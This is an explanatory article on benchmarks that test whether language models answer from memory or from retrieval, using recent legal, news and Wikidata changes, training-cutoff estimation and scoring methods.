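# Does the model remember or look it up? Benchmarks built on recent changes in law and policy

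## What a time-sensitive benchmark tries to measure

Developers train a large language model on an enormous body of text by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. The model's parametric memory is what it can state from those weights alone, without documents or search. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. After that date, parametric memory stays fixed while statutes, tax thresholds and official lists continue to change.

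The usual remedy is retrieval, which means fetching documents when a question is asked, by web search or from a stored collection. Giving the fetched passages to the model along with the question is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. When a RAG system gets a legal question right, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the documents or already had the answer in memory. Time-sensitive benchmarks are meant to reveal which, using test questions with stored answers where the law or official fact behind each question has changed.

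Under Section 574b of the German Civil Code, a tenant who receives notice can object that moving out would cause hardship. Until the end of 2024, the objection had to be in writing, with a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, "text form" has been enough, and an email counts. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) presents a test question on this amendment. A tenant gets notice on 10 February 2025 and emails an objection ten days later, and the landlord rejects it because it is not a signed letter. The question is whether the objection is valid in form. It is, but it would not have been if the same events had happened a year earlier.

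A question's as-of date is the date whose law governs it. The facts imply that date in this example, but other questions state it. The pre-2025 text of Section 574b is the superseded version. A model that applies it to February 2025 gives an outdated answer, meaning a wrong answer that was right before the change.

### The core inference and its assumptions

Suppose a model's training data end in 2022, long before the rule changed, so the new rule cannot be in its parametric memory. If the model answers that the email was valid with search switched on, it either retrieved the answer or guessed, whereas with search switched off it can only have guessed. Benchmarks of this kind rely on that inference, which is only as reliable as its premises.

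In *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) state the main premise formally. Their framework, HybridRAG-Bench, generates questions from recent scientific papers. They assume that every document, extracted fact and answer is "strictly newer than the pretraining cutoff" of the model under test, and conclude that memorisation alone cannot produce the correct answers.

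It can be hard to tell whether a legal change came after a model's training cutoff. The cutoff that a developer states can differ from the real one, which is why *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates cutoffs from models' own answers. An amendment also has more than one date. A legislature normally publishes the new text before it takes effect, and newspapers and law firms write about the bill even earlier. A model whose training data end between publication and the effective date may well have learned a rule that is not yet in force. The date to compare with the cutoff is therefore the one on which the new rule became public.

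Old knowledge is sometimes enough to answer a new question, even one about something that happened after the model's training cutoff. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 901 claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed between October and December 2025. They had six models write a fact-checking article on each claim from memory, then measured how much of the evidence in the human-written article also appeared in the model's. By that measure, 17% to 29% of the claims were potentially checkable without any search, often because a claim repeated or combined information that was public before the cutoff. These figures are rough, because the two meaning-based versions of the measure agreed with human annotators on 76% and 82% of a sample, and two of the six models have no known cutoff.

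Questions built on a reversal are harder to answer from old knowledge. For the tenant's email, knowledge of the old Section 574b leads to the wrong answer. But this is true only if the amendment changes the answer. The legal reviewers who worked with Prior and colleagues discarded generated questions that had the same outcome under both versions.

HybridRAG-Bench lacks that protection, and models that Lin and colleagues prompted directly, with no documents, still got roughly 23% to 44% of the questions right. A good part of this came from counterfactual questions, which ask how a result would change if one factor were different. On papers about AI, Qwen2.5-72B answered 68% of the counterfactual questions correctly but only 21% of the simple lookups. A cautious, sensible answer to a counterfactual question probably requires little knowledge of the paper behind it. Lin and colleagues take the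 low totals to confirm that their questions require external knowledge, which seems fair for the lookups but doubtful for the counterfactuals.

### Three conditions and the gaps between them

Researchers ask a model the same questions under different conditions to see where its answers come from. In the closed-book condition, the model answers without documents or search. In the retrieval condition, the system fetches documents itself. In the gold-passage condition, researchers give the model the passage that contains the answer (for the tenant, the 2025 text of Section 574b) to test only how well it reads. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) further divides retrieval into search over a fixed collection and live search. It calls for all runs to use the same questions and the same time window. Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from the information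 available rather than the model's ability.

Suppose a model takes a hypothetical test of 100 questions and gets 40 right closed-book, 65 with retrieval and 90 with the gold passage. The 40 come from parametric memory and guessing. Retrieval adds a net 25 points. The further 25-point gap between retrieval and the gold passage comes from imperfect search, which either missed the right passage or returned it with others that interfered. The model gets the last 10 questions wrong even with the gold passage, so the fault lies in its reading or reasoning, or in the answer key.

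If all 100 questions concern changes after the cutoff, memory should have contributed nothing to the 40 correct answers. Unless guessing can account for them, one of the premises is false.

A benchmark needs a closed-book run, in which the model sees no legal text, to show whether looking up the law helps. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) includes a German case in which models wrote small programs to apply the minimum number of operations that a hospital must perform each year. Programs written closed-book scored 0.848 in balanced accuracy, which weights the yes cases and the no cases equally. The score was 0.811 with the current regulation and 0.796 with the version correct for the date. This ordering depends on one or two faulty programs, but the paper rightly concludes that the case "provides no evidence for retrieval", since the model seems to have already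 learned the thresholds. The case is also a poor test of whether a system fetches the right version, because the current regulation still lists past years' thresholds in its transitional clauses, and a system that fetches the wrong version can find the right number there.

The gap between retrieval and the gold passage mixes failures that need different repairs. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates them by where the evidence went missing:

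- retrieval failure, where the search returns nothing from the right source
- packing failure, where the evidence does not make it into the text that the model finally receives
- generation failure, where the evidence is there and the model's answer still does not match

Whether more errors come from failed searches or from misreading the retrieved pages depends on the model. *VELD-QA* (2026), a dataset of questions about visual evidence in long documents, compares cases where the search found every needed page with cases where it missed one. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored 2 to 4 points lower than when given the correct pages directly if the search succeeded, and 35 to 39 points lower if it missed a page. Better search would close most of that gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 26 points even when the search found every needed page, usually because it cited the correct page but copied the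 wrong value from it, so better search would do little to reduce that loss.

Current models mostly answer correctly once they have the right text. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the state subsidises and which vaccines it funds. Closed-book accuracy ranged from 51.5% to 92.7%. When given the exact governing clause, every model reached at least 90% on the questions that allow the comparison. Small models use supplied text less reliably. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) classified 2,588 failures that occurred even though the model's input included the passage containing the answer. In 61% of the failures by the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, the output had no meaningful overlap with the passage. Another 24% were refusals.

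The gold-passage condition isn't entirely free of memory either. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) generated questions from daily news between 2020 and 2024 and tested models of that time under all three conditions. When models were given the source article, accuracy approached 90%, but for most models it still fell as the articles got newer. Dai and colleagues suspect that outdated internal representations interfere even with reading comprehension.

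Supplied-text benchmarks, such as the contract dataset CUAD and many LegalBench tasks, give the model the text it must reason about, so they resemble the gold-passage condition run on its own. Their scores measure how well a model reads and applies the text, but provide little evidence of whether it could have found that text or knew that the law had changed.

### Gains and losses behind a net figure

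In the invented test, retrieval raised the score from 40 to 65. Two quite different systems could produce that result.

| Outcome on 100 questions | 30 gained, 5 lost | 25 gained, none lost |
|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book, right with retrieval | 35 | 40 |
| Wrong closed-book, right with retrieval | 30 | 25 |
| Right closed-book, wrong with retrieval | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong both times | 30 | 35 |
| Closed-book score | 40 | 40 |
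| Score with retrieval | 65 | 65 |

The system with 30 gains is better at finding information the model lacks. But it also gets five questions wrong that the model would have answered correctly without retrieval, perhaps because it fetches a superseded version of the statute. The two totals don't show these five errors. To find them, a researcher has to keep the results for each question and count the changes in each direction.

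Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, give the arithmetic. With *b* answers changing in one direction, *c* in the other and *N* questions in all, the net change in percentage points is

Δ = 100 × (*b* − *c*) / *N*

which for the invented test is 100 × (30 − 5) / 100, or 25. Their own use of it concerns false passages. They gave the model o4-mini passages with a planted wrong answer and compared two prompts. One let the model weigh the passage against its own knowledge; the other told it to check the passage for reliability, then answer from it or abstain. Under the second prompt 976 of 1,825 responses switched to the planted answer and 6 switched away from it, a net rise of 53 points. With so little traffic the other way, the net figure hides almost nothing.

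*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) focuses on losses. It takes only the questions that a model answers correctly closed-book and computes the share it gets wrong after receiving an outdated document. On the invented test, the same calculation gives 5 out of 40, or 12.5%. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of 83 medical answers this way, although its closed-book accuracy was above 90%.

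If a model loses only a few right answers when it receives the rule, the losses may be noise. When Epstein ran one model twice under identical conditions, 2.8% of the results changed, or about three per 100 questions. In the main experiment, 684 answers went from wrong to right when the model received the rule, and 26 went from right to wrong. The gains far exceed that noise, but the losses are well within it. McNemar's test, which Epstein uses, as do Lai and Huang, ignores the answers that stayed right or stayed wrong. It measures how surprising the split between gains and losses would be if both were equally likely. If every question postdates the model's cutoff, any lost answers were presumably lucky guesses, so they don't show that the model lost knowledge.

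### Guesses and kinds of error

A model can get about half of a set of yes/no questions right by guessing. If it knows the answer to a fraction *k* of them and guesses on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so a model that knows 20% of the answers will score about 60%. Epstein corrects for this with a chance-adjusted score, (correct − chance) / (1 − chance), averaged over the questions. Chance is one half for a yes/no field, 1/*N* for a list of *N* options, and zero for numbers and free text. Dai and colleagues found that average closed-book accuracy on true/false news questions fell from 65% to 51% between the start of 2020 and the end of 2024, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

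The adjustment for guessing assumes that a model without the answer guesses blindly. When a rule has been reversed, the model may do worse than chance, because one that consistently applies the old law will be wrong every time. ChatGPT-5.1, closed-book, reached the correct outcome on 40% of the amended German provisions that Prior and colleagues tested, but its legal reasoning was fully correct on none of them. They attribute the 40% to the yes-or-no form of many legal questions. The score therefore doesn't show that the model knew 40% of the new law. Grading the reasoning as well as the verdict is a better safeguard, though it takes more work and relies on a grader who can make mistakes.

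Wrong answers also differ in kind, which an accuracy figure alone doesn't show. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the example of a model that names a company's former chief executive. That answer is outdated, whereas an invented name is a fabrication. The two are hard to tell apart from the model's manner. Methods based on uncertainty or on internal signs of truthfulness separated outdated answers from other outputs at close to chance level. A benchmark therefore needs to record the old answer alongside the current one so that a grader can recognise it. Epstein sorted 153 wrong answers from an early run by hand and found that 66% gave a superseded Australian rule, 22% another country's rule, and 12% a value that no rule contains. Another 418 could not be classified, so the proportions are only indicative.

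Some answers fall between the categories. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) has separate labels for responses that mix old and new guidance and for responses that reflect only part of the revision. An answer that accepted the tenant's email but required a handwritten signature on it would mix the old rule with the new one.

Benchmarks should report refusals separately from wrong answers. Two models on the Australian test, Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large, had similar closed-book accuracy, 61.8% and 59.6%. Kimi declined to answer 14.7% of the questions and gave a confident wrong answer to 23.5%, while Mistral never declined and was confidently wrong on 40.4%. This difference matters a great deal to a doctor or a lawyer, but scoring rules often hide it. Dai and colleagues counted refusals as errors, which pushed two models below 50%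 on true/false questions. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), a study of how the date in a model's instructions affects its scores, recommends reporting refusal rates beside accuracy for the same reason.

### Four problems that a score can confuse

A model may say that the email is invalid because it learned Section 574b as it stood in 2022. The benchmark is meant to detect this kind of outdated knowledge, so the wrong answer does not indicate a flaw in the test.

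A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers, or text that gives them away, are in the model's training data. If somebody posted the tenant question online with its solution, for example, a model trained on that page could get a higher closed-book score without understanding tenancy law any better. Epstein keeps 112 of the 142 Australian questions unpublished to guard against this. Contamination and outdated knowledge can both make a model score lower on new cases than on old ones. *LiveMedBench* (2026) reports that 32 of 38 models did worse on medical cases published after their cutoffs than on the full set, by at most 4%. It attributes the drop to both causes, since contamination raises scores on old cases and outdated knowledge lowers scores on new ones. The drop alone doesn't show how much is due to each.

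A question can expire even if it never leaks. Once a developer trains a new model on the current Civil Code, the tenant question no longer requires retrieval. Lin and colleagues tested three models on sports questions dating from March 2024. Qwen2-72B, with a cutoff of June 2023, got 16% right closed-book, and Qwen3-32B, with a cutoff in mid-2024, got 33%. On the questions about fast-changing facts, the score rose from 4% to 27%, even though the newer model is less than half the size. General improvement may explain some of the gain, but the newer model's rating on a general leaderboard was only 6.7% higher. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, plans to test the best models available each year without web tools, drop every question that most of them answer correctly, and generate new ones. This removes both contaminated and expired questions but doesn't show which is which.

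An answer key is stale when it contains answers that were correct when written but are now wrong. It penalizes up-to-date models and rewards outdated ones. Something very similar happened in AusClinBench, where Epstein had taken one answer from a 2017 review although the guideline had changed in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current rule and lost the mark, while eight gave the 2017 rule and earned it. A later release corrected the key.

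Fixing the as-of date keeps the stored answer correct, but the question still becomes less useful as a test of retrieval with each newly trained model. The tenant's email dates from February 2025, so later changes to Section 574b won't affect the answer. If the question instead asked whether a tenant can object by email today, the next reversal of the rule would make retrieval necessary again, but the stored answer would be wrong until somebody replaced it.

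## FreshQA and LiveSearchBench: questions renewed as facts change

Benchmarks about current law need regular updates. Researchers can keep the questions and update the answers, as in FreshQA, or write new questions about recent events. LiveSearchBench generates new questions automatically from edits to Wikidata, the database of facts that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia.

Both benchmarks grew out of work on how language models become outdated. In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou and colleagues trained models on text up to a fixed date and found that the longer after that date a text was written, the worse the models predicted it. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) describes two of the benchmarks that followed. StreamingQA (2022) has 146,000 questions that a system can answer from dated news articles. Researchers can give a system the articles in date order to test how it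 handles new information, but the set of questions is fixed. RealTime QA (2022) took about 30 new multiple-choice questions a week from quizzes on news websites.

### FreshQA: fixed questions, changing answers

FreshQA consists of 600 questions that researchers and freelancers wrote by hand, 500 for testing and 100 for development. Vu and colleagues divided them equally among four groups:

- never-changing, such as which breed of dog Elizabeth II was famous for keeping
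- slow-changing, where the answer typically changes over several years, such as how many vehicle models Tesla offers
- fast-changing, where it typically changes within a year, such as Brad Pitt's most recent film
- false premise, such as the round in which Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he did not play

FreshQA leaves out questions whose answers are likely to change more than once a week and gives each remaining question an expected date for its next review. In a copy on Hugging Face labelled 30 September 2025, the answer to the question about X Corp.'s chief executive is that the company has none, because Linda Yaccarino had recently resigned. Another question, about when the 1927 film *Metropolis* entered the public domain in Germany, has a false premise because the copyright runs until the end of 2046. Its next review is set for 1 January 2047, which assumes that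 nobody will amend copyright law before then. Review dates based on foreseeable events work better for football tournaments and elections than for statutes.

FreshQA's maintainers promise an update every week or on request. A May 2025 copy of the project page on Ecosyste.ms lists near-weekly versions going back to February 2024, but none between 18 December 2024 and 3 February 2025. One question is "By how many seats do Democrats currently control the United States Senate?" Republicans took over the Senate on 3 January 2025, so anyone who tested a model later that month with the December answers would presumably have marked an up-to-date response wrong.

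It is unclear whether the weekly schedule has continued through 2026, but researchers still use the benchmark. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026) compared search tools on the 500 test questions, and all five models were most accurate with their own vendor's built-in search.

### What search added, and what newer models know without it

Vu and colleagues tested their systems on 26 April 2023. Their method, FreshPrompt, searches Google for the exact question and collects the returned snippets with their sources and dates. It sorts the snippets from oldest to newest and adds them to the model's input after five worked examples. The model then reasons to an answer. FreshPrompt raised the accuracy of GPT-4, whose training data ended in 2021, from 28.6% to 75.6%.

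| Question group | GPT-4 closed-book | GPT-4 with FreshPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | 64.3% | 94.4% |
| Slow-changing | 4.0% | 77.6% |
| Fast-changing | 12.0% | 59.2% |
| False premise | 33.9% | 71.0% |

Search added 30 points even on facts that never change, so not all of the improvement should be attributed to fresh knowledge. These scores come from strict grading, in which one wrong or outdated claim makes the whole response count as wrong. Without search, GPT-4 often refused to answer or gave an outdated answer with a warning about its cutoff. Under relaxed grading, which looks only at the main answer, its closed-book score was 46.4%, and search added 31 points instead of 47. For valid questions about the world before 2022, the gain shrank from 30.5 points to 9.9. Much of the gain on old facts under strict grading therefore came from fixing problems outside the main answer.

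FreshQA's answers have stayed reasonably current, but newer models can answer most of its questions from memory. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026), in *LiveNewsBench*, tested newer models on the latest version without internet access. Gemini 3 Pro got 74.3% right and GPT-5.2 got 72.2%, about what GPT-4 scored with Google search in 2023. The comparison is loose because people graded the earlier answers strictly and a model graded the later ones. Even on the fast-changing questions, both models scored about 47%.

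Updating an answer makes retrieval necessary again only if the answer changed after the model's training cutoff. Most of FreshQA's answers change too slowly for that, and some change back to an earlier answer. Vu and colleagues mention the question of which series most recently won the Emmy for best drama. *Succession* was the right answer in 2023, but it had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could answer correctly from outdated information.

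LiveNewsBench replaces the questions themselves. A model drafts new ones from clusters of articles about the same news event, and its makers plan a new release every quarter. On 200 human-checked questions about November and December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 20.5% without internet access and GPT-5.2 scored 21.5%. Search raised DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking's score from 10.0% to 84.5%. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the correct offline answers were good inferences. For example, several models inferred that the CIA was probably the US agency behind a strike on a Venezuelan dock, given its history of covert operations.

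Expired questions also make scores with search harder to interpret. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined this on BrowseComp, a fixed set of difficult web-research questions from 2025. With no tools, the best model answered 44.5% of them correctly in at least one of four attempts. The paper then tested six models with a searchable document collection that had every document supporting the correct answer removed. Their average score fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2%. In a related analysis, more than half of the search queries started from information the model had produced itself rather than found.

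*LiveBrowseComp* takes this as evidence that the models mostly use search to confirm answers they have already guessed. The queries seem to support that interpretation, but the fall in scores is more ambiguous, since a careful model has good reason to drop a guess when it finds no support for it. Either way, a high BrowseComp score with search switched on may depend heavily on memory.

### How LiveSearchBench makes questions from edits

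Wikidata stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. For example, (ICLR 2026, country, Brazil) means that Brazil hosts ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) turns recent triples into questions in four steps.

**Finding the differences.** The program takes two snapshots of the database, *G*₀ and a later *G*₁. It looks for triples that editors have added and for those whose object they have changed:

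Δ⁺ = { *t* : *t* ∈ *G*₁ and *t* ∉ *G*₀ }

Δ° = { (*s*, *r*, *o*₁) ∈ *G*₀, (*s*, *r*, *o*₂) ∈ *G*₁ : *o*₁ ≠ *o*₂ }

The accompanying pseudocode subtracts the first snapshot from the second, which puts changed facts and newly added facts into one pool, and the reported scores do not separate them. The difference matters for a test of outdated knowledge. A changed fact has an old answer that a model may have learned, as with the handwritten signature in the German tenancy case, but a newly added fact may have no earlier answer.

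The program filters out relations that would make uninformative questions, entities with incomplete records or ambiguous names, and statements that editors have marked as deprecated or that contradict others. It also removes near-duplicates.

LiveSearchBench has questions at three levels. A level 1 question, such as "In which country will ICLR 2026 take place?", uses a single triple. At level 2, the program adds conditions until only one entity satisfies them all. The paper's example asks which footballer has played for Real Madrid, Juventus and Al Nassr (Cristiano Ronaldo). At level 3, the program makes one condition vaguer, changing Al Nassr to "a Saudi Arabian club", and adds another link to narrow the possible answers again.

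At each level, the program queries the newer snapshot and keeps a question only if the query returns exactly one result. It repeats the check after turning the query into ordinary English, because the wording or a merged name can make the question ambiguous again. It also logs the snapshots' identifiers and timestamps so that others can trace each question.

The last check establishes that the answer is unique in Wikidata, which is incomplete. If Wikidata is missing a second player who fits the description, the program will accept a question with two correct answers. Five doctoral researchers reviewed all 600 questions for validity and clarity, which should have caught the obvious cases.

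A weaker point is the assumption that a recent edit means a recent fact. An editor can add a nineteenth-century birthplace to Wikidata in June 2025, and none of the filters checks when a fact became true. Ronaldo, for example, joined Al Nassr around the turn of 2023, so a model trained later that year could answer the question about him from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* is stricter. For each recent page that a question depends on, human checkers look for an older page that could replace it, and they discard the question if they can replace every recent page.

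### The gap between memory and retrieval

LiveSearchBench has two batches of 300 questions, each with 150 at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 50 at level 3. One batch comes from edits between September and December 2021, which the tested models had probably seen in training. The other comes from edits between May and August 2025, after the models' training cutoffs. The models have 3 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the stored one exactly, and the averages below give the three levels equal weight.

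| Model | 2021, closed-book | 2021, RAG | 2025, closed-book | 2025, RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 17.0% | 26.7% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.7% | 36.3% | 2.8% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 40.3% | 6.1% | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.9% | 52.8% | 7.0% | 26.6% |

Closed-book scores on the 2025 batch are close to zero, so models could answer few of its questions from memory, however old the underlying facts were. Letting the largest model reason at length before answering made no difference (7.1%). Search-o1, a method in which the model decides when to search, did little better, at 8.3%. Search-R1, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to search, reached 28.4%.

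*LiveSearchBench* reports that retrieval brings only moderate improvements on the 2021 batch and a substantially larger advantage on the 2025 batch. This is true in relative terms, since RAG raised the largest model's score to 2.5 times its closed-book level on the 2021 batch and 3.8 times on the 2025 batch. In percentage points, however, the model gained more on the 2021 batch (31.9) than on the 2025 batch (19.6). Three of the four models show this reversal, and the fourth model's two gains are almost equal.

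The points matter more here because they give the net number of answers that retrieval corrected. Retrieval seems to have worked less well on the new facts, even though the models needed it more. This may be partly because new facts often concern obscure subjects that few web pages cover. *LiveSearchBench* uses this to explain why some methods did worse in the 2025 results on single-fact questions than on level 2 questions, whose extra conditions give a search engine more to work with. The experiments include no gold-passage run that could test this explanation.

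### OKBench: a new benchmark on demand

In *OKBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) object to relying on a central team to keep a benchmark fresh. They provide open-source software that anyone can use to generate a new benchmark at any time. The software collects articles published in the past 24 hours by about 30 English-language news outlets. GPT-4.1 writes five multiple-choice questions per article, and a second prompt filters out those that are vague or refer to "the article". The run for 22 March 2025 produced 2,350 questions for $4.21, while a release of LiveNewsBench costs about $700.

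LiveSearchBench checks answers by querying a database, whereas OKBench depends on a language model to read the news correctly. In a human check, 92% of a sample of 200 questions were clear, and every answer in a separate sample matched its article. Starting from articles gives each question a source, which let Li and colleagues run all three conditions.

The largest models in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families scored between 54% and 57% closed-book, where guessing gives 25%. Adjusted for chance, their scores are about 40%, far above any score on LiveSearchBench's 2025 batch. Some of the questions are about stories that had been running for months, and others are about old facts repeated in a new article. One question that failed the human check was about when the boxer George Foreman was born, and came from the time of his death.

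When given the source article, most models above 3 or 4 billion parameters scored 90% to 95%. Retrieval did almost as well. Llama-3.1-8B scored 93.5% when a keyword search supplied three articles from the same day's news, and 91.2% when the collection covered ten days. With DPR, a newer search method that compares meanings instead of words, it scored only 77.7% on the one-day collection. These results probably overstate how well keyword search would work for a lawyer searching the open web, because the test collection always contains the article behind the question, and a model that writes a question from an article tends to reuse its names and phrases.

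### Scores from different months

Renewing the questions keeps a benchmark current for longer, but each batch has different questions. If one model scores 74% on the March questions and another scores 79% on the June questions, the second model may be better or the June questions may be easier. *LiveSearchBench* acknowledges that part of the drop in scores between its two batches may come from differences between the questions.

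Chance alone can cause small changes in score between batches of questions. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 74% on the kind of question a benchmark draws, and each batch has 200 questions. The standard error of one score is √(0.74 × 0.26 / 200), or about 3.1 points, and that of the difference between two batches is about 4.4. The same model could therefore score 8 points higher or lower next quarter, even if the questions were equally difficult.

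The usual remedy is to compare models only on the same version. Vu and colleagues also ran all their systems on the same day, since search results and commercial models change too. Because anyone can generate an OKBench dataset, Li and colleagues give each one a signature that records the generating model, its settings, the time and a unique code, and ask users to cite it and share the data. Epstein publishes a release history for AusClinBench that states which scores are comparable. Two releases in September 2026 changed the scoring of some questions, so their results can't be compared with earlier ones. For the second, Epstein reran all 25 models on the changed questions. The next two releases only added models, so older scores remained comparable with the new ones.

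Freezing a version brings expiry back, however. To compare results across batches instead, researchers need some independent measure of difficulty.

*LiveBrowseComp* uses people for this. Each of its 335 questions depends on a fact published in the 90 days before its construction, and it leaves out events that made headlines worldwide. Human searchers solved 31% of these questions and 30% of the older BrowseComp questions, and took similar amounts of time. Without search, all the tested models scored below 2%. With search, they scored 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp, and their ranking changed, with DeepSeek v3.2 moving from last of eleven models on BrowseComp to sixth on the new questions.

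Since people found the two sets equally hard, scores most likely dropped because the models could no longer rely on memory. But the newer set could still be harder for models, which may be worse than people at finding obscure recent pages for reasons unrelated to memory. Rerunning a few old models on every batch would take less work than matching the sets for difficulty. A model whose training ended before the earliest batch cannot have learned the new answers in any of them, so a fall in its score with the same search tool would suggest that the new questions are harder or that the web covers their subjects less well.

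### Simple facts and rules with conditions

The automated methods find facts that suit the format of their sources. A Wikidata triple works well for the host country of a conference, and it would work for the name of a new minister or the rate of a flat tax. It is poorly suited to the tenancy rule in Section 574b. A triple could record that the required form is "text form", but the tenant's case also depends on which version of the rule applied on the date of the objection and whether an email counts as text form. Wikidata editors can add start and end dates to a statement, but checking those dates is optional in LiveSearchBench's level 1 query template.

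The level 2 and level 3 questions add complexity by combining several facts to identify one entity. Legal rules are often complex in a different way, because they hold unless an exception applies, and the exception may have its own exception. A system could do very well at finding footballers from lists of clubs and still miss a transitional clause.

Short questions tend to leave out context that news articles can include. One OKBench question asks what share of GDP the British prime minister had announced for defence spending as of 26 February 2025. The date keeps the answer, 2.5%, from becoming outdated. But the prime minister announced that spending would reach that level by 2027, and the question omits that year, which matters as much as the percentage to somebody drafting a budget.

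The newest question sets also avoid reversals by design. LiveBrowseComp removed facts that might change within the 90-day window, and the instructions for LiveNewsBench exclude questions whose answers may change over time. This keeps the answer keys correct and makes sense for measuring search. But as a result, these sets mostly test whether a model can find something it never knew, and rarely whether it will give up something it learned that is no longer true. Zhang and colleagues are working on an extension of LiveNewsBench for questions whose answers change as events unfold.

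## LLMLagBench: finding where a model's training data end

A benchmark of recent changes has to place each change before or after the model's training cutoff. If the assumed cutoff is six months too early, the model may be able to answer six months of questions from memory that were meant to require retrieval. The assumed cutoff may also be too late. For Llama 3.1 8B, *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* used December 2023, the date given by its developer, Meta, but *LLMLagBench* used the model's own answers to place the drop in its knowledge at March 2023. If the March date is right, the model would almost inevitably give an old answer about something that changed that summer, but a benchmark using the December date would treat that answer as an ordinary mistake.

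A stated cutoff can mean two things. *Models overview*, Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, distinguishes the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive, from the later "training data cutoff". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave January 2025 for the first and July 2025 for the second. Coverage of the six months between them is thin, presumably because people keep writing about an event long after it happens.

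Stated dates can also change or conflict. In July 2025 Anthropic gave March 2025 as the reliable date for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but by October its model table gave January 2025. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the table lists January 2026 as the end of the training data, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025. Anyone relying on the second page would set the cutoff five months too early.

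Developers often continue to train a model after the main run, which can add newer text. *FinCutBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial knowledge, notes that DeepSeek gives partial dates for the base version of V4.1 but no overall cutoff for a later update. Developers gave no date at all for 12 of the 35 models in the LLMLagBench paper. Asking the model is not a reliable alternative. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021 as its cutoff, almost three years before the date OpenAI states.

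### From news stories to a boundary

Researchers at the University of Lodz built LLMLagBench from about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, which they grouped by topic within each day. A DeepSeek model drafted about 8,400 questions from the stories. The researchers checked all the questions by hand and kept 1,713, or roughly seven per week.

LLMLagBench was designed around questions that nobody could have answered accurately before the news came out. The question of who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024 meets that test. Questions about the date of Cinco de Mayo and the winner of the 2021 Grand National fail it. The DeepSeek model had taken the Grand National question from an article published a year after the race. An old fact qualifies if it has only just become public. The researchers accepted a question about what Arthur Conan Doyle was doing at the time of the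 1921 British census (apparently holding a séance), because the census records were released in January 2022.

Each model answers every question closed-book and is told not to speculate and to admit when it doesn't know. A DeepSeek model then compares the answer with the stored answer and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points. Its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators on 500 questions (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81 and 0.83). LLMLagBench records refusals separately.

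They put the scores in date order and use an algorithm called PELT to look for sudden drops. PELT divides the series into segments, choosing the number and position of the breaks to minimise

Σ *C*(segment) + *β* × (number of breaks)

Here *C* measures how much the scores vary within a segment, and *β* is a penalty that prevents the algorithm from adding a break for every small fluctuation. For example, if *C* is the sum of squared distances from the segment's mean, then the scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0 have a *C* of 6 as one segment. A break in the middle reduces the total to 1.5, so PELT adds it if *β* is below 4.5.

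Scores don't always fall to zero after the real cutoff, because models can guess when a question has only two plausible answers, and the grader makes mistakes. A model asked when George Foreman died might answer that he is still alive, and the grader might accept this. One Polish model got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff. A few correct answers are therefore weak evidence that a model knows about events in a given period.

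### Where measured and stated dates disagree

Some of the measured boundaries match the stated cutoffs closely, but others are months earlier or later.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | March 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
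| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Grok-3 | November 2024 | December 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March 2024, June 2024 |

A model's training data may extend past an early boundary. The two Llama 3.1 models have the same stated cutoff, but the smaller one's boundary is six months before the larger one's last boundary. Small models retain less of their training data, so their recall can fail well before the data end. Refusals can also produce an early boundary. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of the questions about events after June 2024. If a model has learned to decline such questions, its score may understate its knowledge.

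*LLMLagBench* suggests that models with two boundaries were trained in separate phases, the first ending at the earlier boundary. That may be right for some of them. But more than a dozen of the 35 models, from nine developers, have a boundary in February 2023, and it seems unlikely that so many training schedules coincided. The questions may instead become harder after that month. Question difficulty clearly varies by month on the leaderboard, where almost every model does worse on August 2021 than on the months around it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.69 for July, 1.14 for August and 1.61 for September, a dip that has nothing to do with its cutoff.

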